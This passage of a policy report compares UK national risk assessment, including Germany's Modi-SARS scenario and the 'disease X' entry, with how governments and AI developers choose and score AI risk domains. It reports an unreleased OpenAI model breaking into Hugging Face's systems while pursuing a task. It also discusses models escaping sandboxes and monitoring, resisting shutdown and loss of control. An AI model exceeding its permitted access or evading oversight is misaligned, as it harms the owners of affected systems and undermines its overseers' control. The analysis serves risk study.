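Both countries give planners more information than the UK does, but a German example suggests that this may not lead them to prepare better.

### Germany's fictional coronavirus

German law requires the federal government to analyse national risks together with the states and report the results to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The 2012 report, which the Bundestag received in January 2013, covered a flood caused by melting snow and a pandemic caused by a hypothetical coronavirus called "Modi-SARS". The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, led the pandemic analysis.

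In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people in Southeast Asia, and it takes several weeks for anyone there to recognise how serious it is. Infected travellers then bring it to Germany, where each patient at first infects three others. Over the three years until a vaccine is available, three waves cause 29 million, 23 million and 26 million cases. Some people fall ill more than once, because the virus mutates and they lose their immunity. About one patient in ten dies, at least 7.5 million in total.

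The analysts judged that an event like this would happen once in 100 to 1,000 years. That is a chance of roughly 0.5% to 5% over five years.

Unlike the British officials who wrote the influenza scenario, they assumed the government would try to slow the virus by quarantining people, closing schools and cancelling large events. They still expected hospitals to be overwhelmed. They also expected shortages of medicines, disinfectant and protective equipment, because manufacturers could not meet the sudden demand.

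Seven years before COVID-19, Germany had the kind of scenario that the UK lacked. Its Modi-SARS scenario was far deadlier than COVID-19, but much of the rest was similar, including the type of virus, the repeated waves, the wait for a vaccine and the shortage of masks.

The German government sent the report to parliament for information, so members did not have to vote on it or adopt a plan. The law required an analysis and a report but no action. The federal government had led the analysis, but the 16 states ran most disaster response and planned the hospitals. Germany had no national reserve of protective equipment when COVID-19 arrived, and hospitals ran short of masks in the spring of 2020. The federal cabinet agreed to create a reserve that June.

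Germany did much better than the UK in the first wave. By the end of June 2020 it had recorded about 9,000 deaths, compared with more than 40,000 in the UK, which has a smaller population. But Germany also had more laboratories able to run tests, more intensive-care beds, and local health offices experienced in tracing contacts. These are more obvious explanations for its lower death toll than a report from 2012.

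Modi-SARS is good evidence against the idea that writing a coronavirus scenario would have made the UK ready for COVID-19. A scenario leads to preparation only if a particular organisation has to act on it, with a budget and a deadline. Modi-SARS does not show whether several scenarios are better than one, because Germany wrote only one for a pandemic. That scenario was also extreme, and its death rate of 10% may have made it easier to dismiss.

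### Impact against preparedness

The Academy's alternative is an attempt to build that responsibility into the assessment. It starts from the view that likelihood is too uncertain, especially for rare events and attacks, to be the main basis for setting priorities. Assessors would ask instead how well prepared the country is for each risk that could happen at all. The Royal Academy of Engineering sets out the process in five steps:

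1. Assessors gather data, bring together the people who would deal with the emergency, and map how the risks and the response plans depend on one another.
2. They write a range of scenarios. For a flood, they might vary the place, the depth of the water, how long it lasts and whether it cuts off the electricity.
3. They estimate the range of harm and its maximum, before any response. They record common consequences, such as deaths and displaced people, separately from effects that only this risk would have, and they identify the groups who would suffer most.
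4. They assess preparedness. Departments work together to judge how ready they are for the common consequences, and the department that owns the risk judges its readiness for the rest. They also record who is responsible for mitigation, response and recovery.
5. They plot each risk on a matrix of impact against preparedness.

A risk with a high impact and low preparedness comes first. As departments improve their plans, the risk should move across the matrix, so ministers can see whether anything has changed since the last assessment. Officials also kept citing a SARS plan that Hallett could not find. The fourth step might have exposed this problem, because somebody would have had to produce the plan.

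The Academy tried the method on flooding in a workshop, where participants, including staff from the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs and the Environment Agency, worked through the steps. A workshop like this can show whether people understand the steps and have the information they need, but testing a ranking takes at least two risks. Flooding was also an easy choice because it has long records and experienced responders. The Academy asked the government for a fuller pilot, but again with several versions of a single risk.

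The Academy accepted that likelihood is still useful for frequent events with good historical data, particularly natural hazards. It also said that likelihood matters when a country cannot expand its response quickly. A tidal barrier, for example, takes years to build, so a government must commit the money long before anyone can forecast a particular flood. Whether the barrier is worth the cost depends on how often such floods are likely to happen. The Academy suggested adding likelihood to the matrix or showing it separately, but did not work out how.

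Leaving likelihood out would misdirect spending even when a response can be expanded quickly. For example, two risks might each kill 50,000 people, one with a 10% chance of happening in five years and the other with a 0.01% chance (the figures are invented). If the country has prepared for neither, both have the same place on the Academy's matrix. Suppose the same amount of money could halve the deaths from either one. It would prevent 2,500 expected deaths if spent on the first risk and 2.5 if spent on the second. The first would remain the better choice unless the likelihood estimates were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

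The Academy also warned that preparation for risks the country already handles well could lose funding, especially if those risks are likely. Good flood defences would put flooding in the safe part of the matrix, and a finance ministry might for that reason cut the maintenance that keeps it there.

Preparedness is hard to measure, too. The Academy proposed a scoring index and gave as a possible model the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The UK ranked second in the world on that index in October 2019, a few months before it proved unable to expand its contact tracing. Counting plans and institutions is easier than finding out whether they will work under pressure. Exercises and outside inspections provide better evidence, although they cost more.

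Canada has moved partway toward the Academy's approach. Its National Risk Profile, first published in 2023, assesses the country's capabilities alongside its risks. It began with earthquakes, wildfires and floods, natural hazards whose likelihood is relatively easy to estimate.

The preparedness matrix would probably work best alongside the existing chart. Ministers could use the existing chart to see which severe events are most likely and the preparedness matrix to see which they are least ready for. A risk that looked bad on both would be an obvious priority.

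### What the UK promised in 2022

In December 2021, the House of Lords committee asked the government for two charts, one plotting impact against likelihood and the other plotting impact against vulnerability. It also asked for several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms. The Cabinet Office agreed with these proposals in principle in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), but was cautious about the details.

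Officials would include extra scenarios if this reduced uncertainty and if the effects and the response would be different. These conditions are sensible, since a second scenario that leads to the same preparations wastes effort. But they did not change the usual practice much, as one scenario was still the norm and the new rule allowed exceptions. Earlier NSRA guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), had already told departments to avoid several scenarios with very similar consequences and to write generic ones that represented a type of risk.

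The Cabinet Office promised only to consider a more focused approach to vulnerability and to show more clearly how existing assessments allowed for it. It did not commit to a second matrix. It also put off a decision on the committee's proposal for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would have audited departments' plans. It refused to make operators of critical infrastructure publish audited plans for keeping their services running, on the grounds that departments already worked closely with them. That refusal looked less reasonable after a substation fire closed Heathrow in 2025.

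The government did make several other changes, including the longer assessment period for accidents and natural hazards, rolling updates and a separate process for chronic risks. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, which the Inquiry later released as evidence, the UK Government (2023) listed multiple scenarios among the changes it was already making and said that officials had used the new method to update the NSRA that year.

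The public register of 2023 was much more detailed as a result. In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, and noted that many had previously appeared only in the classified assessment. Officials had also split some risks into separate entries. Animal diseases had one entry in 2020 and now have four, for foot-and-mouth disease, bird flu, African horse sickness and African swine fever. These four occupy three different cells of the 2026 matrix, differences that a single scenario would have hidden.

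### From the Inquiry to the 2026 report

Hallett's recommendation came two years after those promises. The UK government responded in January 2025 and, according to its *Module 1 Implementation Update*, committed to monitoring its own progress. Hallett wrote back in March with further questions, and the government replied in April.

The UK government's Resilience Action Plan followed in July 2025. In its contents list, the part on assessing risk has headings on chronic risks, sharing data and vulnerable people, but none on the number of scenarios.

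A year later, the UK government's report on carrying out the plan still described the NSRA as setting out "a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk". It also said officials were reviewing the method to "consider multiple risk-scenarios", among other aims, and would start applying the lessons in 2027. The government had promised multiple scenarios in March 2022 and listed them as under way that December, but was considering them again in 2026. The current review may be meant to go further than the first reform, which added extra versions of only a few risks. Even so, the main change will have taken at least five years from the first promise.

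The table compares what the Inquiry asked for with the position in July 2026.

| The Inquiry's request | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A wider range of scenarios | Only 5 of the 87 standalone risks seem to have more than one version; a review is under way |
| Prevention and mitigation | There is a new pandemic strategy, but the pandemic scenario assumes no successful response |
| Combined effects of different risks | Departments must show how chronic risks affect acute ones, but they still score each risk separately |
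| Long-term risks | The government has published a separate analysis of chronic risks |
| Vulnerable people | Departments received guidance in November 2025, and a new tool estimates how many people some risks would hit hardest |
| Capacity and capabilities | An internal assessment covers these, separately from the risk matrix |

Officials have made more progress with alternatives that can be added alongside the register than with those that require changing its scenarios.

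Their work on preparedness is closer to what the Academy wanted. Alongside the National Capabilities Assessment, a separate programme now assesses local resilience forums. It began in September 2024 with evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination, and later covered subjects such as flooding, cyber attacks and excess deaths. The government has also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, which involved national, devolved and local bodies over three main days.

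The government used the first findings from Pegasus in the pandemic strategy it published in March 2026, but did not plan to finish the full report until the winter. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had asked for reports within three months of an exercise. The delay matters because many organisations that need the lessons, such as care homes and charities, are outside government.

The public matrix also omits the results of the capabilities assessment, so a company can learn that a risk is severe but not whether the country is ready for it. Secrecy makes sense for attacks, because an enemy could use a list of weak points, but it is harder to justify for floods or heatwaves.

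The House of Lords has since set up a committee on national resilience, which did not appear to have reported by early October 2026.

### The "disease X" pandemic

The pandemic entry is the best test of the reforms because it was the one that failed. After COVID-19, officials replaced the influenza pandemic in the NSRA with a generic one. A version of the assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes it as having an "unassumed transmission route", meaning that planners should not assume how the disease spreads. In its 2026 guide, the UK government calls this scenario "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The government rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25% over five years, and assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

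The UK Government's pandemic strategy lists five main routes of transmission: through the air, through the mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through living carriers such as mosquitoes. Planning for several routes corrects the mistake of planning for the wrong disease. A planner who doesn't know how the next virus will spread has less reason to rely on influenza drugs.

But officials have kept the influenza scenario's percentages for illness, hospital care and deaths. Applied to a population of 67 million, those percentages give the 2025 register's totals of 1.34 million hospital patients and about 840,000 deaths. These numbers suit a virus that spreads through the air, so the scenario is less general than it sounds. A virus that spreads through blood or sex would be unlikely to make half the country ill in a few waves.

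Using a single scenario also leaves a gap between mild and severe pandemics. The Cabinet Office describes its pandemic scenario as unmitigated, meaning it doesn't assume that people change their behaviour or that the government slows the disease. The entry mentions variations, but the matrix has only one position for a pandemic. A separate entry covers smaller outbreaks of emerging diseases, such as Ebola. None of the scored scenarios is a large epidemic that the country might be able to stop with enough effort, which is what the UK faced in 2020.

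The government's own rule from 2022 seems to require more than one scenario here. Masks and ventilation help against an airborne virus, clean water against one that spreads through the mouth, and insect control against one carried by mosquitoes. These responses differ at least as much as those for foot-and-mouth disease and bird flu, which have separate entries.

Two or three scenarios would fill most of the gap left by the single entry: a severe airborne disease that nobody can stop, a less severe one that the country could suppress, and one that spreads in another way. Covering all five routes at three levels of severity would take 15 scenarios, which is hard to justify when the pandemic strategy already deals with the different routes.

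The likelihood score is puzzling too. A chance of 5–25% over five years is about 1% to 6% a year, so the government expects a pandemic this severe roughly once every 18 to 98 years. The scenario has 840,000 deaths, or about 1.25% of the British population. The 1918 pandemic killed about 0.5%, and COVID-19 would probably have killed fewer than 840,000 people even without lockdowns and vaccines. The score looks more like the chance of any serious pandemic than of one this severe. Officials may have reasons to think the danger has grown, such as more international travel, but the guide doesn't give them.

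The UK Health Security Agency's figures add to the confusion. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) covers the same five years but gives each health hazard its own scenario. According to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, the agency puts the chance of a pandemic above 25%, and in one of its scenarios an influenza strain makes more than half the population ill and sends 4% of patients to hospital.

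If the 25% applies to that scenario, the two assessments conflict, because an influenza pandemic of a given severity cannot be more likely than a pandemic of that severity from any cause. The Cabinet Office may have left influenza out of "disease X", the agency may have scored a wider range of pandemics, or the two teams may disagree. Readers could tell which if both bodies published the range of severity each likelihood covers.

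## How AI risk domains are chosen now

The British register has no separate scored scenario for AI, which the government first classed as a chronic risk in 2023. According to CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security*, that year's register mentioned disinformation and harm to the economy but did not assess in detail how AI could threaten the country. Officials have since published a fuller assessment. AI developers and regulators have drawn up their own lists of dangers, using criteria that differ from the government's and from each other.

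### AI in the British assessments

The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 has a four-page entry on AI. It concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The harms it lists include biased decisions, fraud, cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material, and job losses that could reduce income tax receipts. The UK government does not score chronic risks, so the entry does not show which harms officials consider most serious.

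The entry gives seven examples of other risks that AI affects. Five are chronic, including organised crime and disinformation. The two acute risks are cyber attacks and attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Officials wrote that criminals or states could use frontier AI to design biological weapons, but did not estimate how much this raises the chance of an attack.

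The document's closest thing to a written scenario is in its opening advice to organisations. In it, AI helps criminals design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and severe, and many firms cannot hire enough security staff to cope. The example usefully combines three chronic risks, but it is an exercise for readers, and planners would need numbers to prepare for it.

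AI's effect on acute risks should also appear in the scores for those risks. Departments must now show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so the team responsible for cyber attack risks has to consider AI at each update. But the published score may not show this effect. Suppose AI raises the chance that a particular attack happens within two years from 2% to 4% (the figures are invented). Both figures are in the 1–5% band, so the likelihood score stays at 3. Even if the score rose to 4, readers could not tell whether AI or a more hostile foreign state had caused the change.

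The UK government added two entries on national data infrastructure to its risk register in 2026, one for a cyber attack and one for other disruption. Ministers linked the new cyber entries to increasingly capable and widely available AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. Not every new digital risk is linked to AI, since the IT outage behind "digital resilience failure" began with a faulty update to security software.

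A real attack soon followed. In late November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools". *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, WSOC-TV's report of his statement, adds that the authorities did not yet know who was responsible. The statement supports the view that AI now plays a part in serious attacks, but it does not establish whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

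Loss of control is harder to find in the public assessments. The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis does not mention it. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register covered loss of control. He did not commit to including the scenarios. The guide to the July 2026 edition does not list loss of control among that year's additions.

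A lack of precedent cannot fully explain the omission, since officials have written a scenario for a national power outage, which Great Britain has never had. They may think that loss of control is too poorly understood to score, or that it would develop too gradually to count as an acute risk. By November, though, Burnham was calling human control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. He said the government's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

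The timetable for chronic risks is also slow for such a fast-moving technology. The UK government plans a new edition of the analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes scenarios for 2030, from a "slow burn" to a "take-off", that may fill part of the gap by giving departments a common starting point. They describe how the technology might develop, so a department would still have to work out which emergencies each one makes more likely.

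### The missing AI risk register

The AI risk register that Jarvis mentioned is the document best suited to comparing AI risks. The government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation promised a central team to identify and monitor risks from AI. In early 2024 the government said it had set up the team and would consult selected experts on a risk register covering the whole economy, according to a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, *Publication of UK Government's response to 2023 White Paper on AI regulation*. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, reported that the register was meant to be a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups, and to help officials find risks that no regulator covered.

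The team is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Later in 2024, a member of Parliament asked how many risks DSIT had identified and how many it had put on the register. DSIT gave neither number but said that publication would "commence from Spring 2024".

The government does not seem to have published a version of the AI risk register. Jarvis confirmed in 2026 that the register existed and covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those to national security, defence, the economy and society. Outsiders know roughly what it covers, but not how officials choose or score the entries. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers might use a detailed account of how AI could help them. That concern is a weaker reason for withholding the list of domains or the scoring method, both of which the government publishes for terrorism and other sensitive risks.

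### OpenAI's five tests

AI developers have to choose domains for a more immediate reason. Before they release a model, they must decide which dangerous abilities to test for. The clearest published rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that governs how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. A domain becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI tests before each major release, if it meets five criteria:

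1. Plausible: someone can describe a chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have done the same thing, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
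5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a practical way to undo it.

Three domains passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. Self-improvement does little direct damage, but OpenAI tracks it because rapid progress could produce new dangers faster than the company can find and control them.

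None of the five criteria measures probability. "Plausible" requires a believable route to the harm, and a route with a one-in-a-million chance could qualify. Severity is a minimum threshold, so the company does not have to decide whether a domain that could kill 5,000 people matters less than one that could kill 5 million. The top British score for deaths does not distinguish between such tolls either.

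The "measurable" test excludes some very severe dangers. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, called "Research Categories", partly because its staff cannot study nuclear weapons fully without access to classified information. The list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI continues to study these dangers and can move them to the first list later. That is better than dropping them, as British officials in effect did with a coronavirus pandemic when their advisers could not estimate its impact. But the company may still test most thoroughly for the dangers that are easiest to measure.

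The fifth criterion excludes slow harms, much as the national register leaves out chronic risks. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion did not meet the criteria. The company said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules instead.

OpenAI also writes a threat model for each tracked domain, describing how the harm could come about, and uses it to set two levels of ability, High and Critical. A model rated High for biology could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself. These descriptions resemble reasonable worst-case scenarios, but they cover only what a model can do, without estimating how many attacks would follow.

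OpenAI's testers first assume that safeguards do not work. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone may later get more out of it. OpenAI then adds the safeguards back and judges how likely severe harm would be once people can use the model. Assessors can therefore see the danger with and without protection, which they could not do with the British pandemic scenarios of 2019.

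OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can use another model. However, OpenAI's requirements would then fall after the competitor's release had made the world more dangerous.

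OpenAI reviews its list of three tracked domains "periodically", with no fixed interval, or when it learns something significant. It does not rank the domains, but it prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because a biological attack could be more severe.

### When a model crossed the line

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity under the framework. It also discussed a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model was trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

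OpenAI had anticipated a danger of this kind. The cybersecurity entry in its framework describes how a model that can both hack and work alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes (isolated testing environments) and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. However, long-range autonomy was only a Research Category. OpenAI did require a report on safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that cause harm on their own initiative, once a model with long-range autonomy was rated High or Critical in a tracked domain. The breach involved two domains at once, and a list that treats domains separately can easily understate such a danger, though the breach does not prove that fuller tracking would have helped.

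OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly and pausing some Astra work. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. With suitable tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

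Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical rating requires the company to halt a model's development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. In November it released another Critical-rated model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted security customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release decision therefore depended on whether the safeguards and the choice of customers were good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes protection at three stages: research, use within the company, and release to outside users. Testing only before public release would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that nobody outside the company could yet use.

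### Other lists

OpenAI has a second list of domains, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with rules in California and the European Union. The list covers cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's document for managing the most serious risks. Harmful manipulation overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. It is on the new list because OpenAI was now also applying regulators' criteria, not because AI research had made persuasion more severe in the meantime.

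California's threshold for severity is much lower than OpenAI's. The state's frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An event that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's "thousands", and would score 3 out of 5 for deaths in the British register.

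The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the same four domains. Signatories must also look for other risks, considering how quickly a harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it and whether it could set off a chain of further harms. They write scenarios for each risk they identify and estimate the probability and severity of harm, which they may express as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and leave a margin in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards underperform.

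The Code is therefore closer to the national register's method than OpenAI's framework is. But it leaves much of the detail to each company, so two developers could describe the same danger with different scenarios and scales, and a regulator would struggle to compare their scores.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 concentrates on catastrophic harm from four sources: AI that helps people make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps experts make new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security. It has no separate threshold for cyber attacks, the domain where OpenAI reported its first Critical model. The two companies therefore used different lists for broadly similar technology. Anthropic also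 publishes regular Risk Reports that describe the main threats and estimate the danger that remains with its safeguards in place.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, casts its net wider. It reviews the evidence on eight subjects:

- criminal uses of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
- cyber attacks
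- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- effects on human autonomy

It is meant to inform governments, and it does not rank the eight. It can include slow harms, such as job losses, because no company has to use it to make an immediate decision about releasing a model.

| List | Domains | Basis for choosing | Scenarios | Safeguards | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
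| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | AI as a single risk | Consultation with experts; no scores | Short sketches of possible futures | Examples only | Before the end of this Parliament |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cyber; self-improvement | Severity, plus four other tests | A threat model for each domain | Left out of ability tests, then added | Periodic |
| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological; sabotage; automated research | Catastrophic severity | Threat models in Risk Reports | Included in the estimate of remaining risk | Risk Reports every three to six months |
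| EU Code | CBRN; cyber; loss of control; manipulation | Severity and probability | Required for each risk | Included, with a margin for error | At least once a year |
| International report | Eight subjects | Evidence on risks from the most capable AI | None required | Reviews evidence on how well they work | Yearly |

Biological and chemical weapons appear in all four lists that divide AI risk into domains, and cyber attacks appear in three. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists' writers read each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges that a framework from Meta influenced its five criteria and that its reports resemble Anthropic's. The overlap is also only in which dangers to include, which is easier to agree on than how to rank them.

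### Testing for the worst case

A developer can test how dangerous a model could become by trying to make it dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes doing this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before the company released them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove the developer's safeguards, so a test of the model as released would underestimate what a determined attacker could do with it.

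The researchers trained the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it relevant tasks and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained versions with other models.

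The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High in both domains. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The argument is that o3 is below High and the retrained model is weaker than o3, so the retrained model is also below High. This holds only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly and the tests measure the abilities that matter in a real attack. The researchers had a large company's skill and computing power, so their test was more demanding than anything most criminals could attempt. But attackers have years to work on a model after its release, and they may find better methods than existed in 2025.

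The researchers used "worst case" narrowly, to mean the most that a model could do in each of two domains. They did not estimate how many people would try to misuse it, how often those attempts would succeed, or how many victims there would be. The study can therefore help decide whether a model crosses a threshold, but it cannot show whether biology or cybersecurity accounts for more expected harm.

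### Estimating probability and harm

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate those missing quantities for cyber attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues built nine models, each describing a kind of attacker, target and attack. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm from a successful attack.

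An invented example shows why they separated these quantities. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim £1 million.

| | Groups | Attacks per group | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | £1 million | £20 million |
| With AI | 120 | 15 | 3% | £1.2 million | £64.8 million |

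No quantity rises by more than half, but the expected loss more than triples because the increases multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.24). A test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of this increase. The separate figures also help to choose a response. If AI mainly increases the number of attacks, automatic filtering may help most, while backups would become more valuable if each successful attack caused a greater loss.

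The researchers ran a Delphi study, in which human experts made estimates, compared them and revised them. They also used language models to imitate experts, since people could not answer every question for all nine models. They asked both groups to relate an AI model's results on two sets of security tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to its effect on real attacks. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them to get a range of possible results for each of the nine models. The estimates suggested that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though for different reasons in different models.

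The method makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can challenge a particular number. It also multiplies errors, so if the experts overestimate each of four quantities by 20%, the expected loss is about twice the true figure (1.2⁴ = 2.07). The step from test results to real attacks is the least certain, because solving a practice exercise is different from breaking into a company whose staff are watching for intruders. Language models that imitate experts may also share mistakes that asking them more often would not remove.

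The spread of results in a calculation like the one above shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss. It is not an exceedance curve, which would also require estimates of how widely losses vary from one attack to another. Nine attack models also cannot cover every rare disaster.

Cybersecurity is one of the easier domains for this kind of work because attacks happen every day, and police, insurers and security companies keep records of them. Biological attacks are very rare, and no society has lost control of an advanced AI system on a catastrophic scale, so experts in those domains would have far less evidence for correcting their guesses.

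## What AI assessors can borrow and what they should avoid

British officials have spent two decades ranking dangers for which they often have little evidence. AI assessors have the same problem with biological misuse and loss of control, so they have good reason to study the British experience before inventing their own method. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* makes a similar case for risk management in general, and says that AI companies' practices seem to be "evolving in a vacuum".

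### The argument from analogy

Applied to the national register, the argument goes like this:

1. National assessors and AI assessors both compare unlike dangers without knowing exactly how likely or how harmful each one is.
2. Both have limited money and staff time, so they must put some dangers ahead of others.
3. A method that helps with these difficulties in one field should help with them in the other.
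4. AI assessors should therefore consider using the national method.

AI assessors, like governments, have to compare very different risks. Comparing an engineered virus with an AI system that nobody can shut down is much like comparing a pandemic with a failed water supply. Both groups also have to decide where to direct their effort, but governments buy vaccines, store generators and run exercises, while AI teams mostly pay to find out what a model can do.

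The third premise assumes that the national method works, but before COVID-19 it left out a coronavirus pandemic. The analogy therefore supports borrowing only the parts that deal with the shared difficulties. It is also a reason to study the method's failures, which AI assessors could easily repeat.

### Earlier attempts

The most direct attempt is a survey of 64 experts on five threats from AI, described in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by the charity Good Ancestors. The experts estimated the chance that each threat would do at least moderate harm, such as nine deaths or A$20 million of damage, in Australia within five years. They also rated how severe the harm could be. The bands for deaths match the British ones, so "catastrophic" again means more than 1,000 deaths. Two of the threats involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

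| Threat | Experts who rated moderate or worse harm as likely | Experts who rated the potential harm as high | Experts who rated it as catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that make errors or invent results | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% |
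| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The surveyed experts rated error-prone agents as the most likely risk and loss of control as the least likely, but a larger share of them rated the harm as catastrophic for loss of control than for any other risk. Their top priority overall was access to dangerous capabilities, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by people who worked on the survey.

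The article says the research applied the British method. It puts the chance of loss of control at 10–20% within five years and calls the danger comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The comparison is weak, even though the two would share a cell on the British matrix, because the 10–20% is the chance of at least moderate harm, while the British pandemic score is for a scenario with about 840,000 deaths. If the experts rated the worst harm that loss of control could cause, the survey pairs the likelihood of a small event with the severity of a large one, as British officials seem to have done with influenza. The pairing is fair only if the experts rated the typical harm from any event above the nine-death threshold. The survey's phrase "potential severity" could mean either.

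Other authors have borrowed from emergency planning more broadly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to examine how well the US government could detect and respond to three AI threats. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) adapts measures of how well societies withstand disasters.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) reject ranking risks by likelihood and impact because they think AI is too hard to predict. They start from 28 scenarios in four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyber attack) and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. Their criticism of the British assessment is partly out of date because the two-year horizon they describe now applies only to malicious acts. In a small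 pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and it treats the results as tentative.

The recommendations below are inferences from the British experience, except where they name an author who made them first.

### Ranking for response and ranking for investigation

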